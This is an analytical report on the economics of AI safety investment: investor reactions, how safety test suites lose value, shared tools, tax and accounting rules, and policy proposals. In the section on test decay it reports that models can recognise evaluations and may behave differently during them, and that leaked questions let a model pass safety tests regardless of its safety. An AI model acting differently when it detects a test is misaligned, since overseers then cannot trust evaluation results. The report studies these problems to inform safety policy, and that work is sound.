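Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies that built or used the systems. In half of the cases, the company disclosed the type of risk involved neither before the incident nor in its next report. Filings covered the risk types behind 67% of system failures, but only 2% of broader social harms, such as damage to the news media. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

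One reason may be the size of the companies. Five of them, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, account for 76% of the incidents, and a single failure is usually too small to matter to investors in a business that large. Allmendinger and colleagues did not measure the incidents' costs, so they can't tell whether the missing ones were harmless to shareholders or expensive but undisclosed.

Event studies are also less informative about a company as large as Anthropic. Its shares fell nearly 7% on November 24, a loss of roughly $100 billion, during a general fall in AI-related shares. A safety failure that cost the company $10 billion would have lowered the price by about 0.7%, which nobody could have distinguished from ordinary trading. Researchers would need many similar incidents to detect an effect of this size, and the company has been listed for only a few weeks.

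The effects of competition are much easier to see. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares how investors responded to two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. Zhipu's shares fell 35.1% after the release of Kimi K3. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, suffered no significant losses. In *Measuring AI Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, Campos Martins looked for days when AI shares moved sharply for reasons specific to them, and found that the causes were acquisitions, new products, new versions of existing products, and regulation.

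A manager judging by these price movements would conclude that a rival's better model is a serious threat, but would have little evidence on whether investors punish unsafe models, because no listed company that depends mainly on selling AI models has yet had a major accident. Investors may be right to expect safety failures to stay small, or they may not have had to think about a large one.

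## Whether reusable safety work changes the incentive

Even if investors don't value a company more highly for its safety work, the work may pay for itself if the company can use the result on many models. A set of questions written to test one model can also test the next, and one filter can protect every product the company sells. Reuse makes each test cheaper, but the company may respond either by testing more or by spending less.

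### Four properties of intangible assets

Haskel's speech *Capitalism without capital* (2019), which draws on his book with Stian Westlake, describes four ways intangible assets differ from buildings and machines. Intangibles are scalable, their costs are sunk, they produce spillovers, and they are worth more in combination.

A scalable asset can serve many places at once. Haskel's example is the operating manual that Starbucks can write once in Chinese and use in more than 1,200 shops. A safety dataset is just as scalable, since training one model on it doesn't use it up. A monitoring system is only partly scalable, because its running costs grow with use.

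A cost is sunk if the company can't recover it by selling what it bought. A company can resell chips it no longer needs, but a safety test suite is harder to sell. A rival would have to rewrite a suite that reflects another company's rules on medical advice, for example, and showing the questions to possible buyers would make them less useful as a secret test. A company therefore risks losing more money on a safety asset than on hardware of the same price.

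Spillovers arise because rivals can copy an idea without paying for it. Haskel recalls that almost all smartphones started to look like the iPhone after Apple released it, and a published defence against a new attack on AI models can spread in the same way. Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues stress in *The Economics of Intangible Capital* (2022) that companies have to store intangible assets in something. Others may copy safety knowledge that a company stores in code, and the company loses knowledge kept in a researcher's head when that researcher leaves.

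Safety assets are also worth more to a company that owns several that work together. For example, when a monitor detects a new way around a filter, the company can add the example to its training data and use a test suite to check whether the next model has learned from it. Cutting the monitoring budget can therefore also reduce the value of the dataset and the test suite.

### When a test suite pays for itself

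Suppose a test suite costs 60 to build and 5 to run on each model. A company pays 65 to test one model and 90 (60 + 6 × 5) to test six, which is 15 per model.

The suite also has to be useful enough to justify that cost, and old tests become less informative. Suppose the first use is worth 20 to the company, because it prevents accidents and keeps customers. Each later use is worth a share δ less than the one before. The total benefit of N uses is:

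20 × (1 − (1 − δ)^N) ÷ δ

| | δ = 10% | δ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit on the first model | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Second | 18.0 | 10.0 |
| Third | 16.2 | 5.0 |
| Fourth | 14.6 | 2.5 |
| Fifth | 13.1 | 1.3 |
| Sixth | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| Total benefit | 93.7 | 39.4 |
| After running costs of 30 | 63.7 | 9.4 |
| After building costs of 60 | 3.7 | −50.6 |

No company would build this suite for a single model, since it would pay 65 for a benefit of 20. Six uses make it barely worthwhile at δ = 10%, and the company would lose money if δ were above about 12%.

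At δ = 50%, the company should stop after two or three models, because the fourth use costs 5 and is worth only 2.5. It would then recover 20 of the 60 it spent building the suite. More models wouldn't help, since even unlimited free uses would be worth only 40. How quickly a test loses value can therefore matter more than how many models the company plans to release.

### Why safety tests lose value

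In the example, δ works like the depreciation rate that investors apply to research, except that it is per model instead of per year. Nobody seems to have measured it for safety tests. Most of the evidence on how tests lose value comes from tests of ability, such as programming or science, and safety tests may lose value differently.

#### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models' scores are too close to distinguish. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 tests of language models and compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the margin of error. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the tests. The share was 43% among tests under two years old and 55% among those over five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

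If tests wore out at a steady rate, at least three-quarters of the oldest group should have been saturated. Some tests probably wear out quickly while others last, so an average δ would describe neither kind well. Tests with more questions and tests written by experts tended to hold up better. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 tests were private.

Some safety tests remain partly useful after they saturate. If every model refuses all the dangerous requests in a test, the company can't use it to pick the safest model, but can still catch a new version that has become worse. Once models score near the top on a test for dangerous abilities, however, the company can no longer use it to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

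#### Leaked tests

A test also loses value if its questions get into a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment with four base models, which their developers had not yet turned into assistants. After answering one test question, some of the models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers, even though the prompt contained none of those questions.

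Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. Across 20 tests, the Baidu model had the highest average score of the four models, but the lowest once the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions.

The same study gives a very rough estimate of δ. On a set of 63 programming tasks, the output of the model Kimi K3 appeared to reflect knowledge of hidden grading rules for one task, and that of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for nine. If eight more tasks became worthless as tests, the set lost about 13% of its value in one model generation, slightly more than the test suite in the example could bear. But this is weak evidence, because an automatic judge identified the cases and the estimate rests on a difference of eight tasks between two models.

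Keeping safety tests secret may only slow their leakage into new models. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted tests can reach new models indirectly, for example when developers train one model on another's output. A leaked safety test can be worse than no test, because a model that has memorized the right answers will pass whether or not it is safe.

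#### Models that recognize tests

Some models can tell a test from real use without having seen the questions before. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They measured how often a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%.

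In each of the three families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored highest. All three companies have since released newer models, which may be even better at spotting tests.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not behave differently during one. If it does, the company can't solve the problem by writing more questions of the same kind, because the model will recognize those too. The company has to make the whole test more realistic, which is likely to cost more than replacing leaked questions.

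#### New capabilities

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a test as an asset that wears out as models improve. In the paper's framework, a question is most informative when its difficulty matches the ability of the best models. The company learns little from an easy question, because every model gets it right. Replacing it with a hard enough question becomes more expensive as models improve, since fewer experts can write one.

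Esposito and Zhang assume these rising costs rather than deriving them, and AI could make costs fall instead. A company can already have a model draft hundreds of test scenarios, although experts may still need to check them.

New capabilities also reduce the share of risks that old safety tests cover. A suite of chat questions may still measure refusals well, but it can't show what a model would do with access to a company's bank account.

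### What tests cost to build and run

Published costs are scarce and mostly concern tests of ability. In 2025 METR published HCAST, a set of 189 tasks, most of them in software. To find out how hard the tasks were for people, METR had skilled workers attempt them 563 times, which took more than 1,500 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, those attempts would cost more than $150,000, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

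Running tests can be much cheaper. Also in 2025, a team led by Princeton researchers reported spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine tests, or roughly $4,400 per model. The two projects used different tests, so the figures don't give a true ratio of building to running costs, but they fit the example's assumption that building costs more.

Running costs may catch up with the cost of building the suite as tests give AI agents longer tasks. If each run in the example cost 30 instead of 5, using the suite on six models would reduce the cost per model from 90 to 40. That is a saving of 56%, compared with 77% in the original example.

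### Tools that organisations already share

Some of the most widely reusable safety tools are free.

| Tool | Who paid to build it | What it does | Examples of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, released in 2024 | The UK government, through its AI Security Institute | Runs tests and records the results | The institute, METR |
| Petri, released in 2025 | Anthropic | Uses one AI model to probe another in simulated situations, and a third to score the result | Anthropic, the institute |
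| gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025 | OpenAI | Checks content against a policy that the user writes | Online platforms and AI developers |

Safety assets like these can build on each other. Anthropic built Petri on top of Inspect, and the institute then used an early version of Petri to help test one of Anthropic's models. The software that Li and colleagues released works with any test written for Inspect, so its users don't have to build a separate system for each test.

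OpenAI's tool also shows how design can slow a safety tool's loss of value. A company normally has to retrain a filter when its rules change, but gpt-oss-safeguard reads the rules each time it checks content, so the user can just rewrite them. This flexibility takes more compute. When OpenAI released the tool, it said that similar safety checks had used as much as 16% of total compute in some of its recent launches. A company that downloads the model for free still has to pay to run it.

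A developer can have selfish reasons to give a tool away. Outsiders may find its faults and improve it, and customers may trust results more if independent testers use the same software. The developer also loses little if a rival adopts its testing software, since few customers choose a model on that basis.

Test questions are harder to share because publishing them increases the risk of a leak. Esposito and Zhang recommend making testing procedures public but protecting the questions in current use. This would keep the questions useful for longer, but other companies couldn't reuse them freely. Each company might then have to pay experts to write its own questions, even if they all used the same free software.

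### When an AI provider's customers benefit

A developer can also reuse safety work by selling the same model to many businesses. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider and several competing customers. The customers might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to save money but have to pay when it gives a traveller bad legal advice. The companies act in this order:

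1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect.
2. Each customer bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each customer decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The customers decide how much to produce and compete for sales.

More safety data reduces the cost of accidents, but each addition helps less than the last. A customer's cost per unit of output is:

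a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety data, including a baseline of 1 that the model starts with, and k is the customer's own. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits a customer less well than data made for that customer. The parameter a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, while b and β determine how much the customer gains from more data.

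Tsoy solves the model backwards. Each customer wants a total amount of protection, K, at which another unit of data would cost as much as it saves. The customer therefore buys the shortfall, K − n^ρ, or nothing if the provider has supplied enough. Until the provider supplies K, any protection it adds replaces protection that customers would have bought, so reuse lowers their safety costs without making their products safer.

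The provider has already paid for its data when it bargains with a customer over fees. The customer will pay more for a safer model, but the provider receives only a share φ of the gain. Because the provider bears the full cost of the data, it may collect too little data.

Suppose there are ten customers, φ and ρ are both 0.5, K is 8, a unit of data costs 1 for everyone, and customers pay a flat subscription. Another unit of the provider's data saves each customer 0.5 ÷ √n, or 5 ÷ √n for all ten. More data would benefit the industry as a whole until n reached 25. The provider gets only half of the saving, 2.5 ÷ √n, so it stops adding data when n is 6.25.

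| | Provider spends | Each customer spends | Industry total | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider adds no data | 0 | 7 | 70 | 8 |
| Provider maximizes its own profit | 5.25 | 5.5 | 60.25 | 8 |
| Cheapest way to reach 8 | 24 | 3 | 54 | 8 |

The provider spends less than a quarter of what it would spend under the cheapest plan, and the customers make up the difference at a higher total cost. In this example, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't reduce safety.

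The result changes if the provider has more than 32 customers. Its own best choice would then give them more than 8 units of protection, so they would stop buying data and their products would become safer. This assumes K stays at 8. In the full model, more competitors reduce each customer's profit and demand for safety, so the provider could exceed that lower demand with fewer than 32 customers.

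Tsoy also finds that competition can make customers spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit, because each one gains partly by taking sales from the others. Making the provider share the customers' existing liability for accidents wouldn't change total investment, since the provider would recover the cost through higher fees.

Accounting does not affect these results, because every company in the model maximizes its true profit. Capitalizing the provider's data would therefore not fix the underinvestment. Agreeing on a price with customers before the provider collects the data would help more, but each customer would be tempted to let the others pay.

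Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only ordinary errors that become steadily rarer with more data. Customers in the model also respond only to costs they pay themselves. The model therefore can't show whether a provider would spend enough to prevent a disaster that mostly harmed people other than its customers.

### How much of the benefit the company keeps

Estimates for research in general suggest that companies keep a fairly small part of the benefit. In 2013, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen estimated from data on US companies that extra research returned about 21% a year to the company that paid for it and 55% to society. In 2019, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen used later data and put the two returns at about 14% and 58%. A company that required a 15% return would turn down research that returned 14%, although society would gain about four times as much as the company.

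These estimates mostly reflect higher output at other companies, so they would miss much of the benefit of preventing an AI accident that harms the public. The gap could therefore be even wider for safety research.

Companies probably underinvest less in preventing everyday mistakes that customers notice. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that reducing these mistakes helps a developer compete, while preventing a rare catastrophe doesn't reliably do so. Trout adds that companies are likely to do too little basic safety research because it has large upfront costs and rivals can use the results.

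### Paying for safety research together

Companies could share the cost of work that none of them would fund alone. At δ = 50%, the test suite in the example is worth at most 20 to one company after running costs, less than the 60 it costs to build. If four companies could use it, they would gain up to 80 in total, so each could pay 15 toward building it and be left with a net gain of up to 5. But any one of them would do better if the other three paid, so a voluntary agreement could easily fail.

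Trout proposes using insurance to hold such an agreement together. A law would require the leading developers to insure themselves against catastrophic accidents, preferably through a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would have to pay for an accident at any member, so it would benefit from research that made all of them safer. Each developer would help fund that research through its premiums and couldn't leave the others to pay for it.

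American nuclear power companies have a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up a mutual insurer and an institute that inspects plants, does research and spreads good practice. A company must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the inspections help determine its premium. Car insurers set another precedent by developing crash tests long before the US government's road safety agency did.

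The nuclear companies already had insurance from an ordinary insurer, but they acted only after a serious accident. Trout thinks this suggests that mutuals are better at solving shared problems, and that AI companies should start earlier. But it also suggests that companies may not cooperate until an accident frightens them. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has an interest in the idea, although the company did not fund the research.

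Even a well-designed mutual insurer would leave some research unfunded. Trout doesn't expect insurers to pay for entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their members' current products. Insurers would have more reason to fund tests for dangerous abilities or methods for controlling untrustworthy AI agents, because these could reduce claims sooner.

Developers have tried joint funding on a small scale. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a safety research fund of more than $10 million with help from charitable donors. Ten million dollars is about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on research and development in the first half of 2026.

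### What reuse does to the budget

Reuse raises a company's safety spending only if the lower cost leads the company to do much more safety work. In the example, testing six models with the same suite cuts the cost per model from 65 to 15. Total spending rises only if the company tests more than 4.3 times as many models as it would have at 65 each. This could happen if a company that used to test only its main releases starts testing every update. A company may also spend more on a suite's quality if it expects to use the suite for years.

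If a law or the company's own policy fixes the number of tests, reuse reduces spending. Building a separate suite for each of six models would cost 390, while using one suite for all six costs 90. As long as the old questions still work, the models are just as safe. An outsider who saw only the smaller budget might wrongly accuse the company of neglecting safety.

The incentive to wait is strongest when a tool is expensive, easy to share and only slightly profitable to build. At δ = 10%, a company gains about 4 by building the test suite itself, but it would gain about 64 if a rival built an equally good one and gave it away. If it had to choose now, it should rely on the rival whenever it saw more than a 6% chance of getting the suite for free. Waiting is less attractive if the company can't release its model without the suite, or if the suite has to match its products closely.

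Reuse also gives the accounting treatment more influence, because the company pays for the tool long before it has finished using it. Suppose a company must test two models a year for three years. It can build a test suite for 60 and run it for 5 per model, or pay a vendor 20 per model for an equivalent test.

| Yearly charge against profit | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
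| Build, expensing the suite | 70 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Build, capitalizing the suite | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Pay the vendor | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |

Building the suite saves 30 over the three years. But if the company has to expense it, a manager who cares mainly about this year's profit will prefer the vendor, because buying reduces first-year profit by 40 instead of 70. Capitalizing the suite would remove the conflict, since building would then look cheaper every year. But under US rules, the company could probably capitalize only the suite's software, not the questions its staff wrote.

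## Tax rules and proposals to change how safety spending is reported

Tax law has its own timetable for deducting costs. A US company can expense a safety dataset in its accounts and spread the same cost over several years on its tax return, or do the reverse. Only the tax treatment changes how much cash the company has.

### When a company can deduct research

From 1954 to 2021, US companies could deduct research costs in the year they incurred them. Congress passed a law in 2017 that ended this starting in 2022, to help pay for other tax cuts. Section 174 of the tax code then required companies to spread the deduction over five years for domestic research and 15 years for foreign research, starting at the middle of the first year, according to *Rev. Proc. 2025-28* (2025) from the IRS, the US tax authority. In July 2025 Congress added Section 174A, which restored the immediate deduction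 for domestic research in tax years beginning after 2024, but companies must still spread the deduction for foreign research over 15 years.

The table shows the tax that a profitable company saves on 100 of research at the 21% federal rate.

| | Deducted at once | Over five years | Over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 21.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Each full year after that | 0 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Final half-year | 0 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
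| Total | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Present value at a 10% discount rate | 21.0 | 16.7 | 11.2 |

The five-year rule therefore cost a company 18.9 in cash in the first year for every 100 it spent on domestic research, though it got the money back later. If its spending stayed steady, its yearly deductions equalled its yearly spending by the sixth year. A company that doubled its research every year would never have deducted more than about 29% of its current spending. A company could also owe tax while losing money. For example, one with revenue of 1,000, research costs of 700 and other costs of 400 would lose 100. In the first year it could deduct only 70 of the research costs, so it would owe 21% of 530, or about 111.

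Section 174A treats software development as research, so a company can usually deduct the cost of building an evaluation platform at once, even if its accounts record the platform as an asset. Where the work is done matters more. If a US company has the same platform written in London, the deduction is worth about $10 less per $100 spent, before any foreign tax relief. If the company later abandons the London platform, it must write off any asset recorded in its accounts but keep spreading the tax deduction over the remaining years.

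A deduction is worth less to a company with no taxable profit, because the company has to carry it forward. *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States* (Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference using confidential tax returns from 2012 to 2016. The average company earned $0.41 of tax benefits per dollar of research, with a present value of $0.36 after allowing for delays. Young, small companies with losses got only $0.23. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, notes that such a company might choose to amortize its domestic research costs, which Section 174A permits over at least five years.

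#### An exception for very large companies

The largest US companies may owe a 15% minimum tax on a version of the profit in their financial statements, so accounting treatment can affect how much cash they pay in tax. For a company that owes this tax, expensing a safety dataset that costs 120 lowers the tax by 18 in the first year, while capitalizing the cost and amortizing it over three years lowers it by only 6, unless a special adjustment applies.

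These adjustments are still changing. KPMG (2026) reports that the US Treasury recently added one for domestic research costs incurred while the five-year rule applied, to bring the minimum tax closer to the ordinary tax. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, cites Meta, which had to recognize that the minimum tax might prevent it from ever using some of its future tax savings.

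### The research credit and evaluations

A company can also claim a research credit, which reduces its tax bill directly. Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* puts the credit at up to 20% of qualifying costs above a base amount, or 14% under a simplified method. In 2021 companies claimed $22.4 billion in research credits, compared with about $69 billion in tax savings from research deductions.

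To qualify, a company must be trying to resolve a technical uncertainty by comparing alternatives, in order to improve, for example, a product's performance or reliability. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably could meet that test. But the eCFR regulation *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years* excludes "routine or ordinary testing or inspections for quality control", which might include evaluations.

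The neighbouring regulation on deductions defines quality control as checking whether particular units match a specification, and says this does not include testing whether a product's design is appropriate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). The Treasury added the part about design after companies asked about tests of whether a design meets its objectives (Federal Register, 1994).

A company that compares three training methods to see which makes a model least deceptive is testing a design. Running the same questions on every weekly update to confirm that the refusal rate is still above 99% looks more like quality control. A test for dangerous abilities just before release is harder to classify. The company can say it is checking whether the design is acceptable, but the credit also excludes work done once a product is ready for sale or use. A binding policy against releasing untested models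 would support the claim that the model wasn't ready, as it does under the accounting rules.

Monitoring a released model and fixing its flaws would usually fail the same timing test. The credit also excludes foreign research and behavioural science, so a study of how people become dependent on a chatbot might not qualify. Software for a company's own administration has to pass a stricter test of innovation, and the regulation's list of administrative functions includes government compliance. A platform that researchers use in qualifying work is exempt from this stricter test, but one that a company built only to produce reports for regulators might not be.

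### How companies responded to the tax change

*The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) uses differences in when companies' financial years end to study the five-year rule. The rule applied to companies whose 2022 financial year ended in December, but not yet to those whose year ended in September, October or November.

Cash taxes as a share of pre-tax income rose by about ten percentage points more in the first group than in the second. The first group's research spending fell by 0.6% of assets relative to the second group's, or 4.5% of its average level. Among the most research-intensive companies, it fell by 11.6%, or about $18 billion in total. Companies short of money made the cuts, while the others largely kept up their research spending and reduced share buybacks and capital spending instead.

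This evidence is useful because the tax change was almost the reverse of an accounting change. It reduced companies' cash but had much less effect on reported profit, since the accounts record postponed deductions as an asset. Some companies evidently cut research when they had less cash, even without much pressure to protect reported profit.

The study covers only one year, and many managers had expected Congress to repeal the rule before it took effect. Companies might have cut research more if they had believed the rule would last. When Cowx and colleagues limited the affected group to companies that disclosed an effect from the rule, the estimate was the same size but no longer statistically significant. They also measured research as companies reported it, so companies could have relabelled some of their research spending rather than cut it.

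It is too early to tell whether restoring the deduction increased research. The Senate Finance Committee's *Working Families Tax Cuts Spur Investment and Innovation* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, who wrote the tax provisions, as saying that private research has increased since. But AI spending was already booming. Bloomberg Tax's *Week in Insights* (2026) reports that Amazon's US tax bill fell from $7.6 billion in 2024 to $2.8 billion in 2025, when its capital spending was $128 billion. Amazon might have invested nearly as much without the tax savings.

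Part of the tax saving rewards research that was already finished or under way, so it can't have encouraged that research. Companies may deduct their remaining 2022–2024 domestic research costs in 2025, or over two years. Accounting Today's *Trump's tax cut delivers at least $65B windfall to corporations* names Amazon, Meta and Palantir among those that expect to benefit. The extra cash could still fund new safety work, but these companies were not short of money. Gardner (2026), in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*, calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together paid federal income tax of 4.9% on $315 billion of US profits in 2025.

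### What companies will soon have to disclose

A new FASB standard, ASU 2024-03, will require listed US companies to break down the expense lines on their income statements. Calendar-year companies must apply it to annual reports from 2027 and quarterly reports from 2028. For each relevant line, such as research and development, companies must disclose in a note how much was employee pay (including pay in shares), depreciation and amortization, among other categories.

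Readers will be able to see how much of a developer's research budget goes to staff, but not how many of those staff work on safety. Rented computing will probably be part of the remainder, which the company only has to describe in words.

Another standard, ASU 2023-07, already requires companies to disclose significant expenses of each business segment if the top decision-maker, usually the chief executive, regularly receives those figures. It applies even to companies with a single segment. In principle, a developer whose chief executive regularly received a large safety total as part of the segment's results might have to publish it. A company that wanted to keep the figure private would then have a reason not to compile it for the chief executive, even though safety advocates would want the chief executive to see it.

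None of the three state laws on frontier AI appears to require developers to report how much they spend on safety. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Both use revenue to determine which developers have the fullest duties. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. These audits cover safety practices, but an auditor with access to a developer's records would be well placed to check its safety spending too.

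### Five proposals

#### Capitalizing safety assets

The accounting professor Baruch Lev has long argued that companies should record more of their spending on intangibles as assets. Nobody seems to have made a detailed proposal for AI safety, but a rule could let companies capitalize safety datasets and tools, including ones made in-house, that they expect to use on several models. This would reduce the pressure on managers who care about current profit. As Motohashi, Takada and Tseng (2025) point out, studies of US companies under the expensing rule can't show whether a different treatment would change their research, so the evidence for capitalizing comes mainly from abroad.

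The strongest objection to a safety exception is that companies could raise their reported profit by classifying more spending as safety. A company could capitalize a dataset of dangerous requests but would have to expense an equally durable dataset of cooking questions, so it would have an incentive to claim a safety purpose for the second one. Extending the exception to all reusable data would remove that incentive, but would revive the objections that led FASB to drop its broader software plan.

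#### A separate note on safety spending

Companies could keep expensing safety work and report the total in a note to the accounts, so investors could add it back to profit. The closest existing plan is Larsen and Dean's proposal for regular disclosures, which would cover only compute.

A note could also mislead investors, because a company that spends a lot on ineffective safety work would look better than one that solves the same problem cheaply. Developers might object because rivals could use a detailed breakdown to work out how many chips a developer devotes to research.

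#### A minimum share of the research budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They thought a third would be comparable to spending on capabilities, and cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety.

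No leading developer appears to have adopted the target. A third of Anthropic's research and development cost in the first half of 2026 would have been about $3.2 billion. By the earlier rough estimate, its safety compute alone cost $100 million to $540 million.

Newer proposals set a minimum share of compute instead. According to Gan, the forecasting group AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares for customers and transparent safety research, along with a monthly ceiling on risk. Gan asks where the extra safety compute should come from. Taking it from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from capabilities research delays both better models and the day when customers can use the compute this research no longer needs.

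In Gan's main scenario, a developer starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. If customers could use the freed compute immediately, taking compute for safety from them would do less damage per unit of risk removed than taking it from capabilities research. If they could use little of it, capabilities research should contribute as well. Capabilities research also becomes the less damaging source if it starts with more than 64% of compute. One frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so on those figures the compute should come from capabilities research. In Gan's model, it is also better to spend more on safety early, when the knowledge can protect more of what follows, so a constant minimum share would not have the best timing.

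The strongest objection to a minimum share is that a regulator can measure compute much more easily than it can identify its purpose. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a job trains a model or serves customers, but that separating safety from capabilities research is harder. A company could meet the quota by renaming projects or running large, unnecessary experiments.

#### A safety tax credit

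The law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel have proposed using the tax system to encourage AI safety. One version would be a 20% credit on all safety spending. If the credit followed the rule for the research credit, the company would reduce its deduction by the amount of the credit. On 100 of spending, it would receive a credit of 20 and, at a 21% tax rate, save another 16.8 by deducting the remaining 80, for a total of 36.8. The deduction alone would save 21, so the credit is worth 15.8.

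Much of that money would pay for work the company would have done anyway. If a developer already spends 100 and the credit persuades it to spend 110, the government would give up 17.4 in tax to obtain 10 of new safety work. Limiting the credit to spending above a base would reduce the waste, but safety budgets that grow with the business would exceed the base even without the credit. A loss-making developer would also have to wait for the money unless the government paid the credit in cash.

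#### Reporting results instead of spending

A government could instead judge safety spending by its results, so that a company would gain nothing by inflating its costs. Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to buy a product that no one has made yet. For example, a government could promise $50 million for a monitor that catches 95% of hidden attacks in a secret test. Developers could also publish test scores and incident counts, much as mining companies must publish their safety citations.

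But AI developers, unlike mining companies, still choose many of their own tests, so a developer could choose ones its models would pass anyway.

### How well the proposals resist relabelling

*Safetywashing* (2024) shows how easy that choice could be. The study combined models' results on ordinary ability tests into a single capabilities score and compared it with their safety test results. Results on about half of the safety tests were closely related to general capabilities and to the amount of computing used in training. On those tests, a company could improve its safety score by training a larger model.

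The link between safety scores and capabilities varied by subject. Scores for alignment, truthfulness and resistance to fixed attacks rose strongly with capabilities. The link was weaker for bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to changing attacks. More capable models did worse on tests of sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user) and of their potential to help make weapons. A developer that wanted to look safe would therefore prefer to publish truthfulness scores.

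When a safety score is correlated with capabilities, an improvement in it is poor evidence of extra safety work, though people are better off with a more truthful model whatever the cause. Firms could report the score next to the one expected from the model's capabilities. If a truthfulness score rises from 75 to 82, and other models with similar capabilities average 81, only one of the seven points might reflect unusual effort on safety.

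Leaked questions and models that can detect tests complicate this correction, because either could also raise a score above the trend. Gan considers a related problem, safety research that speeds up capabilities. In Gan's model, committing to a constant safety share costs little when safety work doesn't speed up capabilities, but when it does, the cost of any rule changes.

What a company would gain by relabelling other costs as safety spending depends on the proposal. In the first section's example, a company spent 100 on comparisons of model answers, including 30 on answers to dangerous requests. The table shows what it would gain under each proposal by reporting the whole 100 as safety spending.

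| Proposal | Gain from relabelling the other 70 |
|---|---|
| Capitalizing over three years | First-year profit rises by 47 |
| Separate note | Published safety total rises by 70 |
| Minimum share | Company can cut other safety work by 70 |
| 20% tax credit | Tax falls by 11 |
| Reporting results | Nothing |

The minimum share is the most vulnerable to relabelling, because relabelling could reduce the amount of safety work done. The tax credit rewards relabelling most clearly, but it also gives a government agency a reason to check firms' claims. The IRS's *Audit techniques guide* (2005) tells examiners of research claims that "Taxpayer labels are not controlling" and advises them to ask for a description of every project. An examiner could tell whether a project involved an experiment, but would need expert help to judge whether it made a model safer.

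### A model disclosure note

A spending note could limit relabelling by showing dual-purpose work in its own column instead of splitting it between other columns. The draft below uses the hypothetical developer from the comparison of safety percentages and adds figures for data, outside testing and dual-purpose staff.

> **Note X. Safety spending**
>
> | | Safety only | Dual-purpose | All spending of this type |
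> |---|---|---|---|
> | Research staff | 60 | 50 | 300 |
> | Research compute | 30 | 100 | 500 |
> | Compute for customers | 40 | 0 | 500 |
> | Data | 10 | 25 | 60 |
> | Outside testing | 5 | 0 | 8 |
> | Total | 145 | 175 | 1,368 |
>
> Safety-only projects are those that managers approved solely to reduce harm from the company's models. Dual-purpose projects also had a commercial aim, and the table includes their full cost. Managers record each project's purpose before work begins. Staff costs include pay in shares. Compute costs equal logged chip-hours multiplied by the average hourly cost of that type of chip. Compute for customers includes monitors and filters. During the year the company moved projects costing 12 from dual-purpose to safety only. Without this change, the safety-only total would have been 133. The company capitalized 4 of the safety-only total and expensed the rest.

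Safety-only work is 10.6% of the spending in this note, or 23.4% with dual-purpose work included. A reader who distrusts the company's definitions can use the lower figure. The staff row also covers work that a compute percentage would leave out.

An auditor could check the payroll, invoices and chip logs, and confirm that managers recorded each project's purpose before it started. That would make it harder to rename projects at the end of the year. It wouldn't stop managers from describing a commercial project as a safety project from the beginning, so the auditor would also need to read a sample of the project plans with someone who understands the research.
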